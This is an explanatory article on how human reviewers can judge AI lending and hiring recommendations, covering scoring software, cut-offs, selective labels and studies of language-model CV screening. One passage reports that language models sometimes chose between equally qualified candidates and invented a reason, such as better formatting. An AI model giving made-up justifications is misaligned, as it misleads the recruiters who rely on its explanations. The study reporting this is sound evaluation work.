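# What human reviewers need to know to judge AI lending and hiring recommendations

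## What a reviewer of AI lending and hiring recommendations does

Banks and employers use software to recommend who should get a loan or a job interview. The software turns an application into a score, and the score into a recommendation to accept, reject or look more closely. Many organisations then ask a person to review the recommendation. A reviewer is anyone with the task of judging the recommendation and the power to change it, such as a credit officer, a mortgage underwriter, a recruiter or a hiring manager. Laws often use the term "overseer" for this person, and the technology industry uses "human in the loop".

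Organisations rely on reviewers to catch bad recommendations, but reviewers may miss them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to a process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. The reviewer first has to recognise a bad recommendation, which may take knowledge of credit or personnel selection, of the particular software, and of the organisation's goals.

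### A loan application

*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), draws on interviews with people in the trade to describe how a German bank handles a credit application. A front-desk employee takes the application and helps the customer avoid input errors. An outside credit bureau supplies a score, which the bank's own model uses to calculate the risk of default. The model shows the result as a traffic light, using cut-offs the bank sets in advance. Green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow sends the file to a risk analyst, who reviews the customer's finances and makes the final decision.

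The front-desk employee can see the credit score and other data but cannot decide when the light is green or red, though there are exceptions. René Stephan, a business customer adviser, told the researchers about parents on parental leave who seemed unable to get a mortgage until a caseworker called their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually.

American mortgage underwriters see more information on their screens. Lenders that want to sell a home loan to Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys mortgages, can submit it to the company's software, Desktop Underwriter. According to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-03, Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025), the software weighs the borrower's credit history along with factors such as the down payment, the savings left after closing, the ratio of debt to income and whether the income varies. It then returns a recommendation.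 According to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07* (2019), "Refer with Caution" indicates a higher risk of serious delinquency than "Approve", and more risk than the company accepts for loans that go through the software.

The underwriter reads the recommendation in a findings report, which also lists the steps left to complete and some "potential red flags". Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2026) give the wording of the flags in the September 2026 update. One is for a heightened risk that the appraisal overvalues the property. Another is for a borrower who claims to live in the house but has a history of managing rentals, so the claim needs checking. The flags have no effect on the recommendation, according to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022). An underwriter who sees "Approve" and an appraisal warning in the same report has to know that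 the software did not factor the warning into its recommendation. The absence of a flag also does not mean that Fannie Mae has accepted the data.

Fannie Mae describes which way each factor pushes the result but doesn't give lenders a table of weights to check it against. The report also can't reflect facts that nobody entered. The lender still makes the decision. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021) requires the lender to confirm that the borrower's information is accurate and complete, assess the risk, and approve or decline the loan.

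### A job application

Hiring software works from free text, which is messier. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), who worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, divide the process into five stages in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Software first extracts structured information from the CV and the job description, then converts both into lists of numbers, calculates how close the two lists are, and ranks the applicants to make a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

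In the recruiting software Greenhouse, the employer first chooses which skills, experience, job titles and, optionally, industry count, and gives each a weight. The recruiter then sees a table of applicants sorted into four groups, from "Strong match" to "Limited match", and a fifth that Greenhouse leaves for a person to grade. Indeed shows a number from 0 to 100 and a summary of strengths and gaps, while Oracle's *Understand Top Candidate Suggestions* describes ratings of up to three stars each for profile, education, experience and skills. A screen that Workday documented in August 2026 lists which requirements the applicant meets, how each one affected the grade, and where in the CV the evidence is. A recruiter can check these details against the CV, which star ratings alone don't allow.

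Even a simple label can mislead, though. Workday notes that its skills match score, a separate feature, will show "Low" or "Unable to Score" when the application is in a language other than English, contains too little data on skills, or includes a CV in an unsupported format. "Low" can therefore mean either that the applicant is a poor match or that the software couldn't calculate a score.

Shortlists also have unwritten cut-offs. If a recruiter with 400 applications stops reading after the "Good" group, everyone in the "Partial" group is in effect rejected without a person reading their application, even if the vendor promises that humans make every rejection.

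### Scorecards, machine-learning models and language models

How far a reviewer can check a score depends on what kind of software produced it. A scorecard is the easiest to check because it adds up points for each fact about the applicant, so a loan officer with the list of points could redo the sum on paper. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, now uses a scorecard with twelve criteria and a scale from 100 to 999, and shows the bank and the customer the same score. According to the law firm PwC Legal, the previous method used about 250 data points, and a consumer with no record of payment problems now gets 264 points for that alone.

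Lenders usually build scorecards with linear or logistic regression, statistical methods that give every fact a fixed weight. Experian's *The ML divide in credit risk* (2025) reserves the term "machine learning" for more advanced algorithms such as XGBoost. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income exceeds a certain amount. The effect of one fact in such a model depends on the others, so there is no list of points to add up. Banks use additional tools to estimate how much each fact contributed to the result.

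A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, takes the text of a CV and a set of written criteria and generates a rating, often with reasons in fluent prose. The reasons are also generated text and do not record a calculation as a scorecard's points do. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) calls a recommendation valid if it picks out the better candidate on job-relevant qualifications and ignores everything else.

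A language model may give different answers to the same request, so *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) submitted each of 210 CVs to four models 20 times, for 16,800 ratings in all, with the models' randomness setting at zero. The study generated 14 basic CVs with the language model GPT-5.6 and used edited variants of them for the rest, to control which qualifications each CV contained. When 15 experts were asked to confirm how suitable the CVs were, agreement averaged only 81%, so the right answer in hiring is itself somewhat uncertain.

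Lending and hiring are at different stages of adopting these tools. HIIG found that widely used credit procedures in Germany still consist mostly of rigid if-then rules. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that ten of the 13 banks the European Central Bank (ECB) met used AI for credit scoring. This does not necessarily conflict with HIIG's finding, because the ECB picked its sample from banks that had reported using AI. The ten were about 67% of the large banks that reported AI credit scoring in production, which implies some 15 such banks out of the roughly 110 that file this data. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that these banks mainly use models built from decision trees and that none lets a model keep learning after deployment. None of the 13 used generative AI to score credit. In recruitment, by contrast, Punzi and colleagues treat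 the use of outside companies' language models as prevailing practice.

### The people who review

The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different jobs. At some of the banks in the ECB workshops, it meant only explaining a credit decision to a customer who asked. Someone who only does this is not reviewing the recommendation, because they cannot change it.

Front-line staff deal with one applicant at a time and often know things that are not in the file, but their power to act on that knowledge varies. A recruiter can usually ignore a match score, whereas the front-desk employee in HIIG's account can do little about a red light except find a colleague willing to look again. That colleague is a senior specialist, such as a risk analyst, with years of experience in assessing loans and the authority to decide. But the specialist normally gets the yellow cases, which the software marks as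 doubtful. If the software wrongly shows a clear green or red, the file normally goes to the front-desk employee, who cannot change the result. This division of labour works only if the software's errors fall mostly among the yellow cases.

Other staff check the system over many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "real-time" oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which technical staff monitor overall performance, and "compliance" oversight, in which officers enforce legal and contractual duties. In the paper's invented hiring example, software trained on 1,000 earlier applicants transcribes video interviews and rates each person's fit from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, particularly for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower the rating.

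The hiring manager in this example uses a tool that shows audio quality and the transcription error rate, and the manager can set the rating aside and assess the applicant independently. A technician watches for shifts in the ratings of different groups, which no one could spot from a single interview, and can switch the rating software off. Compliance officers judge whether a reported problem concerns fairness. Gaube and colleagues, who describe these roles, noticed a risk that two people formally responsible for oversight would each leave it to the other.

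### Domain competence, system knowledge and AI literacy

Domain competence means knowing enough about lending or hiring to judge whether a recommendation is sound for a particular applicant and purpose. System knowledge means knowing a specific tool's inputs, target variable (the outcome it predicts), training data, cut-offs and known limits. AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can do and how they fail.

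Suppose a fishing guide applies for a mortgage in January. The guide earns about $6,000 a month from April to September and nothing in winter. Someone at the lender has entered $6,000 as the monthly income. Debts and housing costs will come to $1,200 a month, so the debt-to-income ratio is 20%, and the software recommends approval.

A reviewer with AI literacy knows that the output could be wrong and that bad data lead to bad scores. That is a reason to check this file, but it applies equally to every other file. A reviewer who also has system knowledge knows that this recommendation concerns the risk of serious delinquency and that it uses the debt-to-income ratio, which depends on the income entered.

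A reviewer needs domain competence to recognize that a fishing guide's pay is seasonal and know how to assess it. Fannie Mae's *B3-3.3-08, Seasonal Income* (2026) requires at least a two-year history and an average of earnings over the previous two years, plus any from the current year. If the guide earned $34,000 and $38,000 in those two years, the average is $3,000 a month and the ratio is 40%. The loan may still be good, but the software scored it on different figures. The lender's goals also matter, because a bank that plans to sell the mortgage to Fannie Mae has to follow this rule, while one that plans to keep it may have a different policy.

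Reviewers who know lending well can still make mistakes if they don't know which factors the system has already counted. Desktop Underwriter, for example, includes variable income among its risk factors. An underwriter who doesn't know this may enter the correct average income and then count irregular pay against the applicant a second time.

The same holds for a gap in a career. An applicant who returns to work after five years of caring for a child may get a low skills match score from Workday. The gap probably isn't the cause, though a recruiter who has read about biased algorithms may suspect it is. Workday's calculation leaves out how recently the applicant acquired a skill, how long the applicant used it, and the total years of work, so a high score wouldn't have shown that the skills were current either. Whether five years away matters depends on the job. It probably matters more for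 a tax adviser, who has to keep up with changes in the law, than for a warehouse supervisor.

Some of the bank employees HIIG interviewed were unsure whether their credit software used fixed rules or AI, or what its limits were. HIIG warned that this uncertainty could lead staff to accept recommendations uncritically or to question them too much.

### Override and reliance

An override is a reviewer's decision against the system's recommendation. Appropriate reliance means following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject the output even when following it would give better results.

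Reviewers may accept a bad recommendation for reasons other than ignorance. The EDPS points out that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it.

Overriding more recommendations can lead to fewer correct decisions. If 90 of 100 yes-or-no recommendations are right, a reviewer who accepts them all makes 90 correct decisions. A more suspicious reviewer who overrides 20 might catch eight of the ten errors but replace 12 right answers with wrong ones, leaving 86 correct decisions. The overrides could still be worthwhile if the eight errors they corrected would have done far more harm than the 12 they introduced. A training course that only made reviewers more suspicious would also lead them to catch more errors while overturning more correct recommendations.

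Researchers therefore need to find out which knowledge makes reviewers better at telling good recommendations from bad. To do that, they have to know which recommendations were good. This is harder than counting overrides, because a bank that turns down an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan.

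## Working out what the system optimises for

Whether a recommendation is good depends on what the organisation wants from the decision. One bank may want as few defaults as possible, while another accepts more defaults for a higher profit, so the two can be right to make different decisions about the same applicant. Before software can optimise for either goal, somebody has to turn it into a quantity to calculate. That quantity usually leaves out part of the goal, and a reviewer who doesn't know which part may override sound recommendations or accept ones that serve the wrong goal.

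### From a goal to a recommendation

Developers first choose the target variable, the outcome the model will predict. They then collect training data, records of earlier applicants and their outcomes. Once the model produces scores, someone at the bank or employer picks the cut-off score that separates a no from a yes.

Employers want people who do good work but have no direct measure of it, so developers often use a proxy target, a measurable outcome that stands in for good work, such as still being employed after a year. Lenders can measure repayment more directly because they record every missed payment, but they still have to decide how many missed payments make a bad loan. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied small loans that the financial technology company Monedo made in Spain, where a loan counted as bad after at least three consecutive months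 of delinquency. Under that definition, a borrower who misses two payments and catches up counts as a good customer, as does one who skips the rent to pay every instalment on time.

Training data describe the people an organisation chose in the past, under the conditions of that time, and contain little information about anyone else. The cut-off can also be wrong even when the scores are accurate, for instance because the costs used to set it have changed. A bank that raises its interest rates without changing its cut-off may turn away customers who have become profitable.

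A reviewer should know what outcome a tool predicts, over what period, and on whom the developers measured that outcome. The reviewer should also know how much harm each kind of error does, whether it is making a bad loan or hire or turning away a good applicant.

### Where a lender sets the cut-off

Suppose a bank lends $10,000. It earns $800 if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 if the borrower defaults. For an applicant with a probability of default *p*, the expected profit is

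800 × (1 − *p*) − 6,000 × *p*

which is zero when *p* is 800/6,800, or about 11.8%. A bank that cares only about profit should approve applicants below that figure and refuse those above it.

Now suppose the bank charges more, so that a repaid loan earns $2,000. The break-even probability of default rises to 2,000/8,000, or 25%. An applicant with a 20% probability of default would be refused at the lower price but approved at the higher one. On 100 such loans, 20 borrowers would default at either price, but the bank would lose $56,000 at the lower price and make $40,000 at the higher one.

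A credit officer who reads "approve" as "will repay" will misjudge these recommendations. One in five of the borrowers approved at the higher price will default, so a single default doesn't show that the recommendation was wrong. A refusal at the lower price doesn't mean the model predicts a default either, since four out of five of those applicants would repay.

The 20% probability of default may rise when the price goes up. Larger instalments are harder to pay, and customers with better offers will go elsewhere, leaving the bank with those who have no alternative. If the probability rises above 25%, the more expensive loan loses money too.

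The cut-off also depends on how much the lender recovers from defaulters. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate profits for an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest. By their formula, a lender that recovers nothing breaks even at a probability of default of 14.8%, while one that recovers half of what defaulters owe breaks even at 29.5%.

These sums use the chance of default over the whole life of the loan, but a model may instead predict default within 12 months. If 6% of the remaining borrowers default in each year of a five-year loan, about 27% will have defaulted by the end. A credit officer who compared the model's 12-month figure of 6% with the 11.8% break-even figure could approve loans that lose money, even though later defaults cost less because borrowers have repaid part of the loan.

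A lender can also have goals other than profit. The table compares four goals, using the applicant with a 20% probability of default.

| Goal | What the bank needs to predict | What happens to the applicant at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Low losses | Default | The bank refuses at both prices if it has set a ceiling of, say, 5% |
| Profit | Default, and the money gained or lost in each case | The bank refuses at the lower price and approves at the higher one |
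| Affordability | Whether the borrower can repay without hardship | The probability of default doesn't settle it |
| Wider access to credit | Default, including among people with little credit history | The bank may approve, up to a total loss it has agreed to bear |

The low-loss bank turns away profitable customers. With a ceiling of 5%, it refuses an applicant at 8%, even though it could expect to make $256 on that applicant at the lower price. That policy may be sensible for a bank with little capital to spare, and a credit officer who overrides such refusals because the customers look profitable is undermining the policy.

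Affordability needs a different target, because a default model counts a borrower who repays comfortably and one who repays by going without food as equal successes. Affordability can also conflict with profit. Raising the price makes the applicant at 20% acceptable to a bank that wants profit, but it charges more to someone who already has a high chance of getting into trouble. A credit officer whose bank has promised to lend affordably can't take a low probability of default as proof that the bank has kept its promise.

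A bank that wants to widen access has to make some loans whose risk it can't estimate well. It may lose money on them at first, but it gains repayment records for people it used to turn away.

### What a hiring model predicts

Hiring involves the same choices, but people agree less about what counts as success. Suppose an employer needs a salesperson. Candidate A has a 90% chance of staying a year and would sell $100,000 in that year. Candidate B has a 60% chance of staying and would sell $170,000. A model that predicts retention ranks A first. If anyone who leaves early is counted as selling nothing, expected sales are $90,000 for A and $102,000 for B, so a model that predicts sales ranks B first.

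Both rankings are correct for their own targets. But a recruiter who sees a 90 beside A, a 60 beside B and no mention of retention may well conclude that A is the better salesperson. A would rank above B again if each early departure cost the employer more than $40,000 in further lost sales while the job is empty and a replacement learns the work. The recruiter needs to know whether the employer has counted that cost.

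Retention is easy to record, but it is a poor guide to performance because people stay in jobs they do badly and leave good jobs when a partner moves or a manager is unbearable.

Past hiring decisions are the most plentiful data, since every earlier applicant received a yes or a no. A model that predicts those decisions learns to imitate the recruiters who made them, including their mistakes. The best-known example is a CV tool that Amazon abandoned, as Reuters reported in 2018. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) states that the tool penalised CVs containing the term "women", as in the captain of a women's crew team. If most of an employer's past hires were men, a word that appears mainly on women's CVs will be associated with rejection. A model can learn this pattern without any information about who would do the job well.

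The Amazon case is now eight years old, and other hiring tools may not have the same bias. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* tested how language models choose between equally qualified candidates. The models picked White men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. A recruiter who adjusted the models' choices to correct for Amazon's bias would have made the overall imbalance worse.

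Performance ratings come closer to what employers want, but they exist only for people who got the job, they record a manager's opinion, and they can be very scarce. In the company that Li and colleagues studied, 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a rating. That was too few to build an accurate model, so the researchers used hiring as their target and checked it against the ratings afterwards. A tool that predicts recruiters' decisions may have very little criterion validity, which is personnel psychologists' term for the link between a selection score and later performance.

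### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an employer never finds out how a rejected candidate would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome of a past case.

A lender may not know how most of its applicants would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from the US online lender LendingClub, which in 2012 issued 53,367 of the loans in the sample and rejected 337,277 applications, so repayment is unknown for 86% of the applications. The rejected applicants also tended to have lower credit scores. Bücker (2026) found in *The price of a weak shadow variable* that the lowest credit score among LendingClub's funded loans in 2014 was 662, and that 66% of the applications it declined were below that score. A model built on the funded loans has no examples of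 how people with scores below 662 repay, so any prediction it makes about them is an extrapolation.

Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66% of these loans went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved through its usual selection. That selection had kept out many bad risks, but the company's records understated the risk of lending to applicants as a whole.

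Testing a lending model only on accepted customers can underestimate how many bad loans it will approve. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, such a test suggested that about 1.4% of the loans the model approved would go bad, but the figure among new applicants was about 21%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that tests on approved applicants also misrepresent how fairly a credit model treats all applicants. A credit officer who hears that a model is 95% accurate should therefore ask whether the test included anyone the bank would have refused.

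Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference. They estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid and add those estimates to the training data. One version, called parcelling, sorts applicants into bands by score. Suppose 10% of the accepted applicants in a band defaulted. The analyst might assume that 15% of the rejected applicants in that band would have defaulted, label 15% of them as defaulters, and retrain the model. The method is weak because the 15% is a guess about people whose repayment nobody observed.

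Kozodoi and colleagues tested several such methods on the random approvals. They measured the share of loans that would go bad if the lender accepted only the safest 20% to 40% of applicants. That share was 23.9% for a model that ignored rejected applicants. The researchers' own method, which adds only some of the rejected applicants and repeats the process in rounds, lowered it to 22.1%. Labelling every rejected applicant as bad raised it to 31.4%. Credit officers would make the same mistake if they treated an earlier rejection as evidence that the person would have defaulted.

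Bücker's findings are more discouraging. They concern a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. An earlier study, which Bücker co-wrote, had applied a form of reject inference to these data. The method needs a fact about each applicant that predicts repayment but played no part in the bank's decision. The study had used the number of months at the current address. Bücker later found that this barely predicted repayment, and that none of the other 12 characteristics on the bank's scorecard would have worked either.

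Bücker shows that this follows from banks selecting customers by their prospects of repayment. A bank will use any recorded fact that helps predict repayment, which disqualifies the fact for this purpose and leaves only facts that predict nothing. The earlier study estimated that, with the recorded characteristics held equal, the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for a good risk than for a bad one. Bücker found the data compatible with anything from 1.6 times to roughly 630,000 times.

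These problems are worse for some applicants than for others. The German bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so its records held outcomes for about 250 of the almost 3,900 new customers who applied. A credit officer would have had good reason to trust an existing customer's score more than a new customer's, even if the two scores were the same.

The reviewer's decisions also become part of the next training set. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that staff may reject an applicant over a court judgment that the model doesn't include. Later developers then see a rejection they can't explain from the recorded data. If the credit officer writes down the reason, the developers at least know what information the data lacks.

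### An experiment with unfamiliar applicants

Li and colleagues tested whether a hiring model could reduce the problem of selective labels by favouring applicants it had less data on. They used 88,666 applications made between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants without an interview, and the company hired 10% of those interviewed.

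The researchers built two models that estimated an applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. The conventional model picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty, so it ranked an applicant with a less familiar background above another with the same estimate. Both models updated their estimates as the outcomes of their choices became available.

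| | Company's recruiters | Conventional model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of those selected who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The company never used either model to choose interviewees, so the hiring figures for the models are estimates. The models often picked people whom the recruiters had rejected, so Li and colleagues estimated how those interviews would have gone from the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. This works only if the recruiters hadn't noticed something important that was missing from the data. The researchers think the recruiters are unlikely to have done so, because they never met the applicants at this stage and saw mostly the same standardised information.

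The researchers could also check whether recruiters were good at spotting talent, because the company had assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters were good at it, the few applicants chosen by the strict ones should have done better at interview than those chosen by the lenient ones, but they did no better.

The main weakness is that the models predict who gets hired, which depends on the company's interviewers liking the candidate and the candidate accepting the offer. An excellent applicant who took a job elsewhere therefore counts as a failure. To address this, Li and colleagues built a second pair of models to predict offers and found a similar pattern. The conventional version chose Black or Hispanic applicants less than 2% of the time, and the exploring version about 15%. It is less certain whether any of these models would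 find people who do the job better. Higher scores tended to go with better performance ratings, but the relationship was not always statistically significant and could be checked only for the few people who had ratings.

The exploring model ranks some applicants at the top of its list because their backgrounds are unfamiliar to it. A recruiter who didn't know this could mistake these recommendations for errors and override them, which would remove the recommendations that distinguish the model from a conventional one.

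### When a language model scores the CV

With a conventional model, someone can point to the column of past outcomes it was trained to predict. An employer that asks a general-purpose language model to rate CVs may have no such column. The developer trained the model to produce useful text on almost any subject, and the employer adds a prompt and a list of criteria. Together these determine what the score means. None of this requires anyone to compare the scores with how people performed in the job.

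Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, worked out what one such score rewarded. They work for Malt, a marketplace for freelancers, and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model Malt uses. They created 10,800 profiles of software developers from every combination of features such as skills, experience and daily rate, then paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. For each of the 172,800 pairs, they asked the model to rate the probability of hiring on a 10-point scale.

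The model deducted 2.25 points for too little experience, 1.2 for having no track record on the platform, and only 0.7 for skills far from those the client wanted. It also deducted points when a freelancer's daily rate differed from the client's target, even if the freelancer was cheaper. One explanation it gave was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience". Some clients would agree, but others have a small budget and would welcome a low rate. They would need to know that a rate below their target reduces the score.

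The wording of the prompt may matter as well. Hoffmann and colleagues note that asking for the probability of hiring could lead the model to consider whether the freelancer would accept the project, while asking for a "quality score" might not. When they asked the model to rank profiles side by side instead of scoring them one at a time, it relied more on skills and on social and demographic characteristics. An employer can therefore change what the tool favours by rewording the prompt alone. The study covers one fairly old model and French-language prompts, and the importance of each characteristic will differ with other models and prompts.

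*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* tested whether language models pick the better-qualified candidate. Earlier tests had compared the models with recruiters' ratings or past hires, and so treated possibly mistaken human decisions as the right answer. This study generated CVs that met the requirements of 186 job descriptions. It then removed one to three required qualifications from some CVs and added one to three preferred qualifications to others, so that it was clear which CV in each pair was stronger.

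When the CVs differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger one in 87% to 93% of pairs and GPT-5 in 83% to 90%, depending on which model had written the CVs. GPT-4o mini did so in 50% to 59%. When the CVs differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were right at least 98% of the time. All these models are more than a year old, and larger and newer ones generally did better. Most of the errors were failures to choose, which a recruiter can easily spot. It is harder to notice the reverse error, in which models sometimes chose between equally qualified candidates and invented a reason, such as better formatting when the formatting was much the same.

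High marks on this test show that a model can follow a job description, but not that the description lists the right requirements. If an employer demands a degree for a job that people without degrees do just as well, a model that always prefers graduates will get full marks and still reject good workers. The researchers describe success on the test as necessary but not sufficient for validity in real hiring.

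A model can also be good at finding qualifications and still be influenced by how applicants present them. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested six small open models on CVs that described the same competence in different ways. Models that were better at identifying strong candidates were not necessarily more consistent across these versions. Even if a tool has passed a test of how well it identifies qualified candidates, a recruiter still has reason to wonder whether it scored a plainly written CV fairly.

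Employers may struggle to find out what their tool rewards. Punzi and colleagues suggest that developers of recruitment software state the system's objective, how the system calculates it, why they chose it, and which features of a candidate they assume will predict job performance. A company that builds on another firm's closed model may be unable to state all of this, because the supplier is only required to give it general information. It can still test the system, for example by removing one item from a CV to see how the score changes. This shows whether the item affects the score, but not whether it matters in the job.

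### Who needs to know the objective

One might object that front-line reviewers should check the facts and leave the objective alone, since managers choose the goals and developers build the models. A credit officer who questions the cut-off may end up applying a personal lending policy, and two applicants with identical finances could then get different answers depending on who reviewed their files. Recruiters also have their own favourites, and at the company Li and colleagues studied, recruiters' choices predicted hiring worse than the models did.

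The objection is right about who should set the objective, but the reviewer still needs to know what it is. The bank refuses the applicant with a 20% probability of default at the lower price. The credit officer can't move the cut-off, but an officer who knows that it depends on price can see that the refusal is correct for this loan and that a loan at a higher price might be available. The officer can then ask whether the applicant could afford it. An officer who doesn't know this may tell the applicant that the bank expects a default, or may override the refusal because four out of five such borrowers repay.

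In the salesperson example, the recruiter likewise can't retrain a retention model to predict sales, and shouldn't quietly reorder every list by personal instinct. But the recruiter can tell the hiring manager that A is first because A is likely to stay, and ask whether that is what the manager wants for this vacancy. If the employer lets recruiters add people to the shortlist, the recruiter can add B and record the reason. If many vacancies raise the same issue, the recruiter should tell the people in charge of the tool, who can change the target for everyone.

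Bank supervisors recognise a role for users too. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2026, recommends stating a model's purpose clearly when development begins and notes that a sound model can still carry high risk if people misapply it. Users are often well placed to notice such misuse.

In hiring, it is also less clear who sets the objective than the objection implies. In a small company, the recruiter who reads the results may also have set the criteria and weights in software like Greenhouse's. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot sets the objective with every prompt.

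How much a reviewer needs to know depends on what they are allowed to do. A reviewer who can only correct data errors needs to know which inputs matter, but little about profit margins. A credit officer who decides borderline cases needs to know the period, the cut-off and the reason for the cut-off. Neither needs to know how to build the model, and a page of plain answers to the four questions would probably cover most of what they need. This reasoning can identify the information a sound decision depends on, but it can't show that people who receive the page make better decisions. Some might misuse it, for example by ignoring a retention score altogether because it "only" predicts retention.

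Sometimes nobody at the organisation can answer the questions, which may happen when an outside vendor supplies the score. The recruiter can still use such a score to decide which applications to read first, but rejecting people because of it is harder to defend, since the recruiter can't say what a low score means.

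## Judging a single recommendation

A credit officer who knows what the model predicts and where the cut-off lies still has to judge whether a particular recommendation is right, with only clues to go on, such as a payslip that doesn't match the stated income. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats this kind of work as signal detection, the psychologists' term for looking for something that is only sometimes there. Most recommendations contain no error for the reviewer to find, just as most scans contain no tumour for a radiologist to find.

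A reviewer can miss an error in a recommendation or raise a false alarm by overriding a correct one. An employer who judges reviewers only by the errors they catch will overlook the false alarms.

### When overrides reduce errors

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 60 of the errors but also overturns 90 of the 900 right recommendations. That leaves 40 missed errors and 90 new ones, or 130 in all, so the organisation would have done better with no review.

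This reviewer corrects 60 errors and so breaks even at 60 false alarms, which is 60/900 or about 6.7% of the right recommendations. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, the reviewer would overturn only 27 right recommendations, and total errors would fall to 67. In general, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, review reduces errors only when

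*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

The formula means that a reviewer who reduces errors with a poor system can add errors with a good one. Suppose the vendor improves the software until only 20 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong. The reviewer, who still catches 60% of errors and overturns 3% of correct recommendations, now corrects 12 errors and creates about 29, so the total rises from 20 to 37. The reviewer has fewer errors to correct but sees more correct recommendations, and overturns some of them by mistake.

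Telling reviewers to be more careful about overriding helps only up to a point. Signal detection theory treats the ability to tell errors from right answers and the readiness to raise an alarm as two separate things. The reviewer who caused 90 false alarms could cut the false alarm rate to 3% by being more cautious, but would then miss some errors that looked only mildly suspicious. In the simplest version of the theory, where the strength of the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong recommendations, this reviewer would catch about 36 errors instead of 60. Total errors would fall from 130 to 91, still well above 67. More caution can't bring the total down to 67. The reviewer would have to notice something in the files that separates good recommendations from bad ones more sharply, and more knowledge might make that possible.

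These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful, but for the bank in the earlier example, a defaulted loan costs far more than a repaid one earns. A credit officer there who turns approvals into refusals increases the bank's profit if more than 11.8% of those borrowers would have defaulted, so the officer can be wrong about most of them and still help the bank. An officer who turns refusals into approvals increases profit only if more than 88.2% of those borrowers repay. These thresholds consider only the bank's profit and leave out any harm to applicants who are refused loans they would have repaid.

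Reviewers therefore also need to know when a recommendation is sound and should be left alone. They have to recognise when a worrying detail is already factored into the model's recommendation, or is too weak to change it.

### From a doubt to a decision

Knowing that a recommendation is wrong doesn't help much if the reviewer can't act on it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing a system reduces its risks only if four conditions hold. "Causal power" means the person can change the outcome, which the front-desk employee facing a red light at a German bank mostly can't. "Epistemic access" means knowing enough to see that something is wrong and which action would fix it. "Self-control" means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which gets harder for a recruiter on the 200th application of the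 day. "Fitting intentions" means wanting to do the job properly.

Sterz and colleagues don't list competence as a separate condition because a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. They expect domain expertise to help mainly with epistemic access, and they require only enough knowledge for the purpose. How much is enough depends on the job, and they deliberately leave it open. The conditions come from conceptual analysis rather than an experiment, so they can explain why a knowledgeable reviewer might fail but don't show how often that happens.

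Gaube and colleagues break the knowledge condition into three parts that an employer can check: the information has to be available, and the reviewer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. In their video interview example, any of the three can fail.

Say an applicant gets a rating of 48 out of 100. The hiring manager can't tell from the rating alone whether the transcript was bad, and needs the tool that shows the transcription error rate. Even with the tool, the manager has to check it, and Gaube and colleagues list large numbers of applicants and limited time as reasons why a problem might go unnoticed.

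Suppose the manager sees that the software got a quarter of the words wrong. If "I managed the accounts" became "I damaged the accounts", the rating is worthless. If the errors are mostly in filler words, the rating may be fine. The error rate shows that the 48 is unreliable, but not that the applicant is good. Adding ten points to compensate would be a guess, so the manager has to assess the applicant independently.

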